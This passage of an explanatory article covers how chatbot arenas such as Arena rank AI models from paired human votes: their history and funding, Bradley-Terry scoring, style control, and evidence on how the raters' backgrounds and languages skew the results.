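# Chatbot arenas: ranking AI models by human votes, and how raters' backgrounds bias the result

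## What is a chatbot arena?

A chatbot arena is a website that ranks AI chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A visitor types a request, two chatbots answer it without showing their names, and the visitor picks a winner. The site uses a very large number of these votes to estimate how strong each AI model is, and publishes the ranking as a leaderboard.

The largest of these sites is Arena. It began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena before taking its current name in January 2026. Every major AI laboratory uses it, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). A high rank is good publicity for a new model, and a low one is awkward.

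The ranking depends on the people who vote, called raters. They differ in politics, country, language, schooling, profession and age, and these lasting attributes (a rater's background) may affect which answer they prefer. If they do, a different group of raters could rank the same models differently. Researchers have only partly established how much this matters in practice.

### One battle, from prompt to vote

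Suppose a visitor types, "Write a polite but firm email to my landlord. The heating has been off for six days." The site picks two models from its pool, sends both this text (the prompt), and displays their answers side by side as A and B. This comparison is called a battle. Model A writes three warm paragraphs that include an apology for the trouble, while Model B writes five lines with a deadline in the last one.

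The visitor can vote immediately or keep chatting. A follow-up such as "mention that I have a baby" goes to both models, and each continues from its own earlier answer, so after a few turns the visitor is comparing two whole conversations. The page has four voting buttons: one for each answer, one for a tie and one for "both are bad". The vote ends the battle and reveals the models' names.

That order is deliberate, because someone who knew that B came from a favourite company might vote for the company. For the same reason, Arena throws out votes from conversations in which a model reveals who made it. Visitors can also choose a model by name and chat with it, but those chats are not battles.

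The site does not define "better". One person can vote on tone, another on whether the legal position is right, and a third on which answer needed less scrolling, all using the same button. Voters do not have to check facts or give a reason, and visitors who have what they came for can close the page without voting.

The site then pools all the votes and fits a Bradley-Terry model to them. This statistical model gives each competitor a single strength score and predicts who wins a matchup from the difference between the two competitors' scores.

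### Why use votes?

The older way to compare AI models is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Benchmarks work well for arithmetic or multiple-choice biology, but badly for tasks like writing an email to a landlord. There is no answer key for that email, because many different versions would do the job and people will disagree about which is best. Much of what people ask chatbots for is like this.

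Another weakness of fixed tests is that their questions tend to end up on the web. Developers train models on text from the web, so a model may do well because its training data included the questions. In an arena, visitors write their own prompts on the spot, so there is no list of questions to memorise. Developers can still train a model to give the sort of answer that visitors reward, which is harder to stop. Arena also argues that everyday use produces "signals of real-world utility that no static benchmark can capture on its own".

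Developers can also grade open-ended answers by hiring experts, which is expensive, or by using a second AI model, which is cheap, but someone has to check that its grades match people's preferences. Arena's visitors judge answers in exchange for free access to strong models.

Asking raters to choose between two answers, instead of marking each out of ten, also avoids differences in how people use the scale. One person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine, but "I prefer B" means much the same from everyone. However, the vote doesn't record how strong the preference was, so a battle in which B was slightly better leaves the same record as one in which A was useless.

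### From student project to company

Chatbot Arena opened on 24 April 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research collective with roots at Berkeley that also built Vicuna, an early open chatbot. Wei-Lin Chiang, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Ion Stoica founded the company behind the arena. The arena added image support in June 2024 and left LMSYS for its own website that September. LMSYS explained in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the project had matured enough to stand alone and that a separate platform would give it more independence.

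LMArena became a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month, at a valuation of $600 million. It promised at the time that it would always be "a neutral, open, community-driven space". On 16 September 2025 it began selling a service that, by its own description, provides enterprises, developers and AI laboratories with evaluations that draw on human feedback.

In January 2026 the company raised another $150 million. One of the two lead investors was UC Investments, the asset management arm of the University of California system (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026), so the university where the project started now owns part of the company. LMArena's press release (2026) put its valuation at $1.7 billion, nearly triple the figure of the previous May, and listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it works with. The company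 changed its name from LMArena to Arena three weeks later, on 28 January. The "LM" stood for "language model", and by then the site also ranked systems that make images, video and web pages.

The chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* on 29 June 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $100 million within eight months of the paid service's launch. An annualised figure projects the current rate of income over a year, so the company had not necessarily earned $100 million by then. Angelopoulos did not say how much came from AI laboratories and how much from other businesses. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures jointly led the most recent funding round, which raised $200 million in October 2026, according to *Arena*, a company profile by the investment-data firm Preqin. The three rounds total $450 million.

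Arena now earns money from companies whose products it ranks, much as credit-rating agencies are paid by the issuers of the bonds they rate. The parallel isn't exact, because visitors cast the votes rather than Arena's staff, and nothing in the company's account of its revenue indicates that a customer can buy a higher place. The more realistic worry is that a laboratory gains an advantage, unrelated to who the raters are, if it can test more often or see more of the votes. Laboratories test unreleased models on the site under codenames (OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared there as "summit"), and Arena had counted more than 300 such tests by April 2025, months before the paid service existed.

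Participation has grown even faster than the business. By April 2025, after two years, the arena had collected a little over 3 million votes. In January 2026, LMArena reported that visitors had cast 50 million votes since May 2025, across text, images, video, search and web development. The latest available count, which Angelopoulos gave in late June 2026, was more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month. Five months earlier, Arena had reported 5 million monthly users in 150 countries.

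If the company counted votes the same way throughout, roughly 95% of them were cast after April 2025. Any study that relies on votes from 2023 or 2024 therefore describes a small group of early voters, and today's voters may not have the same backgrounds or tastes. The totals also work out to eight or nine conversations for every vote. Some of those are chats with a single named model, where there is nothing to vote on, but the ranking still reflects only the conversations in which someone chose to vote.

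When LMArena reported the 50 million votes, it had released only 145,000 battles for anyone to study, about 0.3% as many. Since February 2026 the company has also funded outside research on evaluation through an academic partnerships programme. This is useful, but it means that some of the people studying arenas have a grant from the largest one.

Arena has recently moved beyond comparing two answers. In November 2025 it introduced Code Arena, for models that write software over many steps, and around the end of May 2026 it launched Agent Mode. An agent is an AI model that carries out a longer task by itself, such as by searching the web, running code and revising its own work. A month after launch, Agent Mode was handling more than 5 million turns a month and growing 10% a week. Angelopoulos advertises that the related Agent Arena measures "objective task completion and hallucination rates",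 a hallucination being a false statement that a model presents as fact. People can check whether a model completed a task or made a false statement, but not whether a warm email is better than a brisk one. The company seems to have concluded that its customers want to know about both.

### Other arenas

Arena lets anyone vote and makes registration optional, which brings in more votes but makes it harder to know who the raters are. Several other arenas have a different policy.

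The data-labelling company Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025. It collects votes from people on Scale's own platform and breaks down the ranking by attributes such as age, education and language. Prolific, a firm that recruits paid participants for research, created HUMAINE. Its raters are recruited in the United States and Britain to fill demographic quotas, and they judge the models on several qualities as well as picking an overall winner. Some governments run or support national arenas, mainly to collect preferences in their own languages. The best known is compar:IA, a project of the French state, which shows the models' names and an estimate of the energy each answer used after the user votes.

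In all of these, a person sees two anonymous answers and chooses between them. They differ mostly in who the raters are, which makes them useful for testing how much the choice of raters matters.

### What does it mean to call a vote biased?

People who complain that arena votes are biased can mean at least three things, and each has a different remedy.

One is **taste**. Suppose one rater prefers the warm email to the landlord because she has to deal with him for another year, while another prefers the brisk one because he has already written twice. Neither is wrong, and more information wouldn't settle which email is better. If people with a certain background more often share the first rater's preference, background affects the votes, but no single vote needs correcting. The most a ranking can do is show each group's results separately, so that readers can look up the people who resemble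 them.

Another is an **unrepresentative mix of raters**. Suppose that half of chatbot users prefer warm emails and half prefer brisk ones, but those who prefer brisk ones visit the site more often and cast four out of five votes. The brisk model will win 80% of its battles against the warm one. Every rater votes honestly, but the total misstates what users want. This sampling fault is closest to what statisticians mean by bias. In principle, giving more weight to the people who vote too little can correct it, provided that someone knows who they are.

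The 80% accurately records what Arena's own visitors like, but Arena has claimed more than that. Angelopoulos compares taking part to democracy and writes that "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people". But an election has a register of voters and a limit of one ballot each, whereas anyone can vote on Arena, most people never do, and an enthusiast can vote every day.

Votes can also reflect **error**. For example, a rater asks for 17% of 2,350. Model A correctly answers 399.5. Model B shows its working in neat steps but makes a mistake in one and gets 389.5. The rater doesn't check, finds B more thorough, and votes for it. That vote is wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on the rater's preferences. If most people make the same mistake, neither more votes nor a perfectly representative sample of the population will correct the result. Correcting it requires raters who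 know the subject, or a check against the right answer.

An arena vote records a preference, and people can prefer a wrong answer. Preference and correctness often agree, since people generally dislike wrong answers when they notice them, but they don't always notice. In March 2026 Arena published results from BullshitBench, which asked more than 80 models questions with nonsensical premises and recorded whether they objected or played along. The share of clear objections ranged from 2% for one model to 91% for another. A visitor who asked such a question in good faith could easily miss this difference in quality, or even prefer the model that played along because it at least gave an answer.

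Real votes often mix these things. If someone asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, a rater may prefer one answer because it is better organised, because it fits their politics, or because it repeats a mistaken belief they hold about the evidence. The site records the same vote in each case. So when one group of raters favours a certain model, researchers cannot tell from the votes alone whether the group has different tastes or shares a mistake. They also need evidence such as a fact-check of the answers or the raters' own reasons for choosing.

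## How do votes become a ranking?

Arenas need to account for the strength of each model's opponents when ranking models, because the share of battles a model wins depends on which models it faces. Some pairs meet far more often than others. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported early data in which GPT-4 Turbo had met Claude 2.1 in 3,053 battles and the much weaker Llama 2 7B in only 106. If those counts had been reversed, GPT-4 Turbo would have won a larger share of its battles without being any better.

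### One number for each model

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A's strength is a and B's is b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp(x) is the constant 2.718… raised to the power x. When the two numbers are equal, the formula gives 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and no lead gives quite 100%.

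These units are awkward to read, so arenas convert them to the Elo scale, which comes from the rating system Arpad Elo devised for chess. If p is the predicted chance that A beats B, then

gap in points = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of A winning. Odds of ten to one correspond to a gap of 400 points, and a gap of 100 points means a win rate of about 64%. Small gaps mean very little, since a model that leads by 10 points should win only between 51% and 52% of battles. One unit in the first formula equals about 174 points.

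Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 50 to every score would change no prediction. Each site therefore has to fix one model's score and measure the rest from there. LMArena (2025) tracked scores over time by holding Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, at 1114. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) sets Llama 4 Maverick at 1000. This means a score of 1100 on one site can't be compared with a score of 1100 on the other.

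### A worked example

Suppose three invented models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, compete, and each pair meets in 100 battles. When Ash meets Birch, visitors vote for Ash 50 times, for Birch 30 times and for a tie 20 times. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model, so Ash has 60 wins and Birch has 40. The other two pairs have no ties.

| Pair | Wins | Win rate in the votes | Win rate from the fitted scores |
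|---|---|---|---|
| Ash v Birch | 60–40 | 60% | 62% |
| Birch v Cedar | 60–40 | 60% | 62% |
| Ash v Cedar | 75–25 | 75% | 73% |

To get from the votes to the scores, start with a guess. For any guessed set of strengths, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each vote, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole set of votes. A computer then searches for the strengths that make this probability as high as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and with this formula it is the same calculation as a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. In practice the computer minimises the sum, over all battles, of

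−[h log(p) + (1 − h) log(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted chance that the first model wins, and h is 1 if it did, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a tie.

This example can be solved by hand. At the best-fitting strengths, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which for Ash is 60 + 75 = 135. Because the results are symmetrical, Ash must lead Birch by the same amount as Birch leads Cedar, so we only need to find that lead. A lead of 0.4 gives Ash 128.9 predicted wins, 0.6 gives 141.4, and 0.494 gives 135.0. A lead of 0.494 is 86 points on the Elo scale, so if Cedar's score is fixed at 1000, Birch gets 1086 and Ash gets 1172.

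The last column of the table doesn't quite match the votes. Two steps at 60% imply that Ash should beat Cedar 69% of the time, but visitors preferred Ash in 75% of those battles. No three scores reproduce all three results, so the fitted scores only approximate the votes. The approximation can be poor. If Ash beat Birch 60–40, Birch beat Cedar 60–40 and Cedar beat Ash 60–40, all three would get the same score, even though voters had a clear favourite in every pair.

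The formula can also compare models that have never been matched directly. According to Arena, the average score of the top five models on the text leaderboard has risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. That gap implies the newer leaders would win more than nine in ten battles against the old ones. The estimate relies on a chain of intermediate models, each matched directly against the next.

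The formula accepts only a win, a loss or a half, so votes for the "both are bad" button count as ties. SEAL Showdown's raters also have four buttons (left, right, both good, both bad), which Scale AI reduces to the same three values. Two excellent answers can therefore affect the scores in the same way as two useless ones, and a high rank doesn't mean that raters found a model good enough. Ties also pull models' scores closer together. If the scores predict that Ash will beat Cedar 73% of the time, a tie credits Ash with only half a win and lowers its score. Later versions of the Bradley-Terry model give ties their own probability, but the arenas just count them as half a win.

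### Why not update the scores after every vote?

Chatbot Arena at first used the chess rating system, in which a player's score changes after each game by K × (result − predicted result), where K sets how fast scores change. If K is 32 and two models both start on 1000, a win moves the first model to 1016 and its rival to 984. If the first model then loses, it drops to 998.5 and its rival rises to 1001.5. If the loss came before the win, the first model would finish ahead instead, even though each model would still have one win.

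Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, because those games better reflect their current strength. Most AI models don't change after release, and an arena has the complete record of battles, so it can fit all the votes at once and ignore their order. LMSYS first tried to make the scores more stable by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the results. In December 2023, it replaced this method with a single Bradley-Terry fit. The average scores hardly changed, but the estimates of uncertainty became much more accurate.

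The new method assumes that a model stays the same, but companies can change the models they host without notice. When LMSYS separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had previously counted as one, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS considered three explanations: visitors preferred the older version, the older version had never been compared with newer models, or the mix of visitors had changed between the two periods. It put the March version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes that version was still doing well. This is evidence against the last two explanations, which the original scores alone couldn't rule out.

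### How certain is a rank?

With only 300 votes, some of Ash's lead over Birch could be luck. LMSYS estimated this uncertainty with the bootstrap. The computer draws 300 votes at random from the real 300, putting each one back before it draws the next, so some votes turn up two or three times and others not at all. It fits scores to this new sample, then repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. For Ash's 86-point lead, the interval would run from about 30 to 140 points, or from a 54% win rate to a 69% one. Four times as many votes would roughly halve its width.

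Repeating the fit so often takes a lot of computing. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site switched on 23 July 2025 to an equation that gives almost the same intervals directly. Chiang and colleagues had favoured an equation of this kind in 2024. The intervals on the live site are now fairly narrow. LLM Reference, a site that tracks Arena's published tables, recorded Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place on 28 October 2026 with a score of 1527.5 (interval 1518.1 to 1536.9) and 4,403 votes.

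These intervals account only for chance variation in the votes collected. If the site attracts the wrong mix of raters, more votes from the same crowd will narrow the interval without correcting the error. The standard calculation also treats votes as independent, but one person can cast many. In LMArena's data from mid-2025, about 30% of votes were second or later votes within a single session, and one session contained 118 votes. If a person's votes resemble one another, the published interval is too narrow.

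Until recently, a model's rank on Arena was 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. SEAL Showdown used the same rule in 2025, but it produced many ties. Arena now sorts models by score into a "raw rank" without ties and adds a "rank spread" from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow. The best place is the rank under the old rule. The worst is 1 plus the number of rivals whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own.

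The scores and intervals below are sample results from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, and are based on votes from April to July 2025. The ranks come from applying each rule to the sample's ten highest-scoring models, and they show how different the two rules look.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank, old rule | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
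| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082–1114 | 2 | 2 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 2 | 3 | 2–8 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 2 | 4 | 2–9 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1078 | 1071–1085 | 2 | 5 | 2–9 |

Grok 4's raw rank was third, but the votes were consistent with any rank from second to eighth. Both rules are also rather conservative, since two models' intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is statistically significant.

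### Which models meet, and which votes count?

A site can save votes by choosing pairs cleverly. Chiang and colleagues set the chance of showing a pair in proportion to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

where n is the number of times visitors have already judged the pair and v is how variable the results have been. This is the amount by which one more vote would shrink the uncertainty about that pair. If two pairs are equally variable, one with 10 votes is over 900 times as likely to come up next as one with 1,000. In a simulation built on 213,576 real votes, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates to a set precision, against 6,800 for random pairing. For the scores themselves the saving was small, 16,400 votes against 17,200.

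SEAL Showdown uses the same formula, but one of the two models must be the one the user is already chatting with. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes the simpler method Arena now uses, which typically gives each public model the same chance of selection, with some adjustments. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

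Uneven pairing can shift the scores as well as their precision. Suppose Ash and Cedar met in 1,000 battles instead of 100, and Ash still won 75%. No win rate has changed, but the compromise now fits the pair with the most votes more closely, and Ash's lead over Cedar grows from 172 points to 188. To prevent this, Arena gives each battle less weight the more often its pair meets. The company says this keeps the scores "unbiased" however it chooses the pairs, but the weights don't correct for which people vote.

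Arena also discards some votes before the fit. In July 2025 it tightened two filters. One limits repeats of the most common prompts and removes around 10% of votes. The other catches conversations in which the visitor tries to find out a model's identity and removes under 4%. In September 2025 Arena added a filter for people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

The company has given few details of that last filter, but Chiang and colleagues tested an early version of the idea. They compared each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs, and flagged people whose choices were too often unusual. They tried it on 50 users, including 25 they had picked out by hand for typing nonsense or repeatedly sending "hi". A strict setting flagged 13 of those 25 and one ordinary user. A looser setting flagged 21 of the 25, but also eight ordinary users. This kind of test can't distinguish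 careless clicking from a consistent but uncommon taste, so it might remove some of the raters whose preferences differ most from the majority's.

### Style control

People tend to vote for longer answers. Scale AI found that an answer won only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (A token is a chunk of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words.) Those figures don't show that length caused the votes, since a longer answer may also contain more useful information. But a developer who wants a better rank could try making the model's answers longer.

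Arenas deal with this through style control, which adds terms for the look of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

Each z measures a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ (gamma) measures how much that difference affects the vote. The computer estimates the γs and the models' strengths together. It can separate them because style varies from battle to battle. A model that usually writes long answers will sometimes give the shorter one, and the votes in those battles show how much length was helping it. The strengths a and b then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

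LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this on Chatbot Arena with four measures: length, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length, z starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that proportions matter more than raw counts. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, though the difference is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then rescaled the measures so that their effects are comparable. Length had by far the largest, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, the usual meaning of such rescaling, then being longer by that much is worth about 43 points. That would be half of Ash's lead over Birch.

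GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th in the ranking and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. It gained more from the control for formatting (16th to 8th) than from the one for length (16th to 14th), so a factor with a small average effect can still greatly change one model's rank.

The same thing happened with newer models on SEAL Showdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 1st without any style control but fell to 4th once Scale AI controlled for length, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 5th to 10th. OpenAI's o3, which often left its answers unformatted, rose from 9th to 5th when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone. Scale AI also controls for loading time, because its users favoured the slower answer. Scale AI suggests that people take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but admits that something unmeasured could explain the pattern.

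That caution applies to style control in general. LMSYS pointed out that an answer which explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, so the correction may remove some real quality along with the padding. It hoped to test this with randomised trials. Style control also treats taste as a distortion, even when a rater simply prefers a brisk email to a long one. And it estimates a single γ for all raters. If students like long answers and busy professionals like short ones, the adjustment reflects the average of the two, weighted by how often each group votes.

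Style control is now the default view of Arena's text leaderboard, according to LLM Reference. Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings with and without it. In August 2025 the company made the version without style control the default for search, after noticing that style affects votes differently there. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tried adding emoji and emotional tone to the measures.

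Arena has since used the same method for problems unrelated to style. When a visitor picks a single model to chat with, the site now sometimes turns the chat into a battle between two random models. It began doing this in 10% of such sessions in March 2026 and has counted the votes since 12 May. In these battles, visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a term for each preference. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reproduce Arena's announcements, list no further change to the text formula up to 3 December.

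### Categories, languages and the missing rater

Arena also publishes dozens of narrower rankings, including ones for coding, mathematics, creative writing and hard prompts. Each applies the same calculation to a subset of the votes, so its intervals are wider. In November 2025 Arena added an Expert ranking, which uses the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, and eight rankings for occupational fields such as medicine and law. It also ranks models separately for several languages. English prompts fell from 77% of the data in January 2024 to slightly more than half by mid-2025, so the overall ranking now depends more on other languages.

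All of these categories describe the prompt rather than the voter. The medical ranking uses votes on medical questions, and the voters may be doctors, patients or students. The French ranking uses votes on French prompts, which may be written by people in France or Senegal, or by students learning French in the United States. An AI model does much of the sorting, so replacing that model can also change which prompts a category includes. When LMArena changed this model, the share of prompts labelled as instruction following fell sharply, mainly because the new model applied the label more strictly.

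With every correction included, the formula has terms for the two models, the style of their answers, their position on the screen and the company behind the earlier conversation, but none for the rater. Researchers can add terms for groups of raters if someone has recorded the groups, but the standard calculation gives each chatbot one number and predicts the same result whoever is voting. The 62% chance that Ash beats Birch could mean either that every visitor leans slightly towards Ash or that 62% of visitors always prefer Ash and the other 38% always prefer Birch, because both would produce the same scores.

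## Who casts the votes?

Nobody outside Arena knows who its voters are, and the company itself may have only partial information. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) conclude in *Whose Facts Count?* that Arena ranks what "English-speaking, technically-oriented early adopters" prefer. That is plausible, but only the voters' use of English has been measured directly, in conversations from 2023. Their technical orientation is inferred from what people ask about, and nobody seems to have measured whether they are early adopters.

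### What Arena records and what it publishes

Arena's public data include many details about each vote but almost none about the voter. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* lists the main fields in the mid-2025 release: the two models, the winner, the text of the conversation, its length and formatting, labels such as maths or creative writing, and IDs for the vote and the session. None of these fields gives the rater's politics, education, ethnicity, age or job.

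The 2025 release of the votes identifies users only within a session, so researchers can't follow one person from visit to visit. Caoui (2025) notes this limit in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, which uses the votes to study demand for chatbots. A release from the summer of 2024 did include user identifiers, and in it 49,382 users cast 106,134 votes, or just over two each.

In the site's first months, its founders counted users by IP address. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the million conversations it released, which took place from April to August 2023, came from 210,479 IP addresses. An IP address identifies an internet connection, so an office of forty people may count as one user, and one person with a phone and a laptop may count as two. IP addresses also reveal a rough location, but the released records omit them.

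LMArena presumably knows more about its voters than it publishes, since its *Privacy Policy* covers information on "how, when, where and by whom" a piece of content was collected. The company has said that its users come from 150 countries, but it doesn't seem to have published how many come from each, or any breakdown by age or education. It describes its participants broadly, as everyone "from AI enthusiasts and students to researchers, developers, and everyday users".

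The most specific figure is that 25% of users "do software for a living". It comes from an interview with Angelopoulos at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, according to the show notes for Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, which also say that half of all users were logged in. The notes don't give the basis for the 25%. Summify's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, a machine-written summary of the same interview and so a weak source, mentions surveys and an analysis of prompts, and lists response bias as a possible problem. If programmers were more willing than other visitors to answer a survey, for example, the true share would be lower.

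Even so, no country has close to a quarter of its workforce in software. If the figure is roughly right, programmers are heavily over-represented on Arena, although three in four users do something else.

### How much of the voting is in English?

Zahra and colleagues randomly sampled 600 conversations from the 2023 corpus and counted how many were in each language, using labels that software had already assigned. They compared each language's share with estimates of its share among the world's internet users, which they attribute to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

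| Language | Conversations in the sample | Share of sample | Estimated share of internet users |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 458 | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| Chinese | 11 | 1.8% | 19.4% |
| Spanish | 10 | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| German | 8 | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| French | 7 | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Arabic | 1 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Hindi | 1 | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Indonesian | 1 | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Other | 103 | 17.2% | 26.1% |

Six hundred conversations are enough for this purpose, because chance alone would move the English figure by only three or four percentage points. *WildChat* (2024), which compared several collections of chatbot conversations, put English at 78% of the turns in the whole corpus. The shortage of other languages is also uneven. Portuguese and Russian were the second and third most common languages in the corpus, but the table includes them under "Other".

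The bigger difficulty is that the corpus contains no votes and mixes battles with chats in which the visitor talked to a single model. Nearly half of the million conversations were with one version of Vicuna, the site's default. The audit therefore describes people who chatted on the site in its first five months. An unknown share of them voted, and almost all of Arena's votes came later.

The language mix has changed a great deal since then. By Caoui's count, English made up 54.3% of battles in the summer of 2024 and 52.5% between April and July 2025. Measured against the same estimate for internet users, English was over-represented by about 27 percentage points in 2025, down from 50 in the audit. That left English with twice its expected share, so the complaint still holds, though less strongly. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that more recent data would be better and that the estimates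 for internet users can be disputed.

Language is also a poor indicator of someone's background. An engineer in Bangalore may write to a chatbot in English because she works in English, or because she thinks it answers better that way. Counting by language would group her with a retired teacher in Ohio. The comparison is also between conversations and people, so an English speaker who has several conversations can be counted several times.

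Internet users may be the wrong comparison group, since many of them don't use chatbots. English also dominated other early collections of chatbot conversations. It made up more than 92% of the turns in ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share.

### What do the prompts suggest about the voters?

The main evidence that the voters are a technical crowd is the topics of their prompts. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They had an AI model write a short English description of each prompt's topic, whatever the prompt's language, and used software to sort the descriptions into 400 clusters by meaning. A stronger AI model proposed broader categories for the clusters, and the researchers corrected the result by hand, moving 13% of the clusters. They ended up with 53 mid-level categories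 inside eight large ones.

About 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that developers and AI practitioners are over-represented among the users.

Other counts of much the same data are lower. LMArena classed 25.8% of recent prompts as coding. Caoui assigned each English-language conversation to a single topic and classed 13.1% as coding. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. The 30% figure includes questions about choosing between AI models or setting up a server, which a narrower definition would leave out.

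Caoui's count uses the same categories as OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT conversations, so the two can be compared. Coding and maths were roughly three times as common on Arena, making up about 17% of the English battles in 2025 and 5.1% of ChatGPT conversations. Of the English battles, 41% were requests for information, 19% for practical guidance and 14% for help with writing, which Caoui considers broadly in line with what people ask ChatGPT.

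Someone who asks a coding question isn't necessarily a programmer. The share of prompts about coding also doesn't show whether many visitors ask such questions occasionally or a few ask them all day. Reportedly, 25% of users work in software, which is consistent with many coding prompts coming from programmers, but if Arena derived that figure partly from prompts, it isn't independent evidence.

A few prompts show what kind of visitor wrote them. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", a question that AI enthusiasts use to catch models out, and more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two answers to a greeting are usually much alike, yet visitors picked a winner 79% of the time. These visitors seem to be trying out the site rather than looking for help. But these two kinds of prompt make up only about 1% of the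 total, and a visitor who tests models with a clever legal question would be much harder to spot.

The mix of topics affects the ranking. Jung and colleagues ranked the models within each category and compared each result with the overall ranking, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and for servers and storage, but only 0.70 for the visible parts of websites and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Having more data analysts among the voters would have improved Claude's position, even if everyone's taste in answers had stayed the same.

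Jung and colleagues also built a tool that lets users choose how much each topic counts. Users can give more weight to data processing, but not to votes from data analysts, because the vote data doesn't show which voters are analysts.

### How do people end up voting?

Arena's raters choose themselves, which statisticians call self-selection. A person affects the ranking only if they hear of the site, visit it, enter a battle and vote, and they may come back to vote again. Self-selection distorts the ranking when voters' preferences differ from those of people who don't vote.

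Small differences in visiting and voting habits multiply. Suppose that 250 of every 1,000 users are programmers, who visit eight times a month and vote on one visit in five. The other 750 visit twice a month and vote on one visit in ten. The programmers cast 400 votes and everyone else casts 150, so a quarter of the users produce 73% of the votes. These numbers are invented, and the real imbalance could be smaller or reversed. But the example shows why we can't work out programmers' share of the votes from Arena's 25%.

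The site's benefits probably attract some people more than others. In 2023 the founders encouraged people to visit by regularly publishing new rankings, which mainly interest people who already follow AI. Latent Space's notes mention early access to unreleased models and the thrill of being among the first to vote on them. Free use of expensive models appeals more widely, and a student who can't afford a subscription may come for that alone.

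This is the best argument for calling Arena's raters early adopters, but it is based on incentives rather than measurement. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most users were "LLM hobbyists and researchers". They ran the site and may well have been right, but they cited no survey. Caoui describes the users as researchers, engineers and technically engaged early adopters, also without measuring this. In mid-2023 almost anyone who visited an experimental site to compare chatbots was an early adopter. The label is less obviously true now that the site has more than 10 million visitors a month. Those visitors are still a small minority of chatbot users, since Caoui reports that chatbots already had hundreds of millions of weekly users in mid-2025.

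LMArena has said that its anonymous battles, changing prompts and "rotating users" are designed to reduce bias. Hiding the models' names limits favouritism. But if the site's visitors tend to prefer one kind of answer more than the wider public does, the rankings will still favour models that give it.

Caoui suggests that technically engaged users may be more sensitive than the public to small differences in quality or formatting, so their votes would exaggerate how much those differences matter to most people. That is reasonable, but testing it would require votes from people whose backgrounds are recorded.

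### Does it help to know who the raters are?

Scale AI has records of who votes in SEAL Showdown. It admits only verified users and allows each one account. Its figures from September 2025 show that the raters are an international group, mostly young and unusually well educated.

| Attribute | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Education | Professional degree 35.3%, college 32.0%, graduate degree 21.3%, high school or less 5.1%, other 6.4% |
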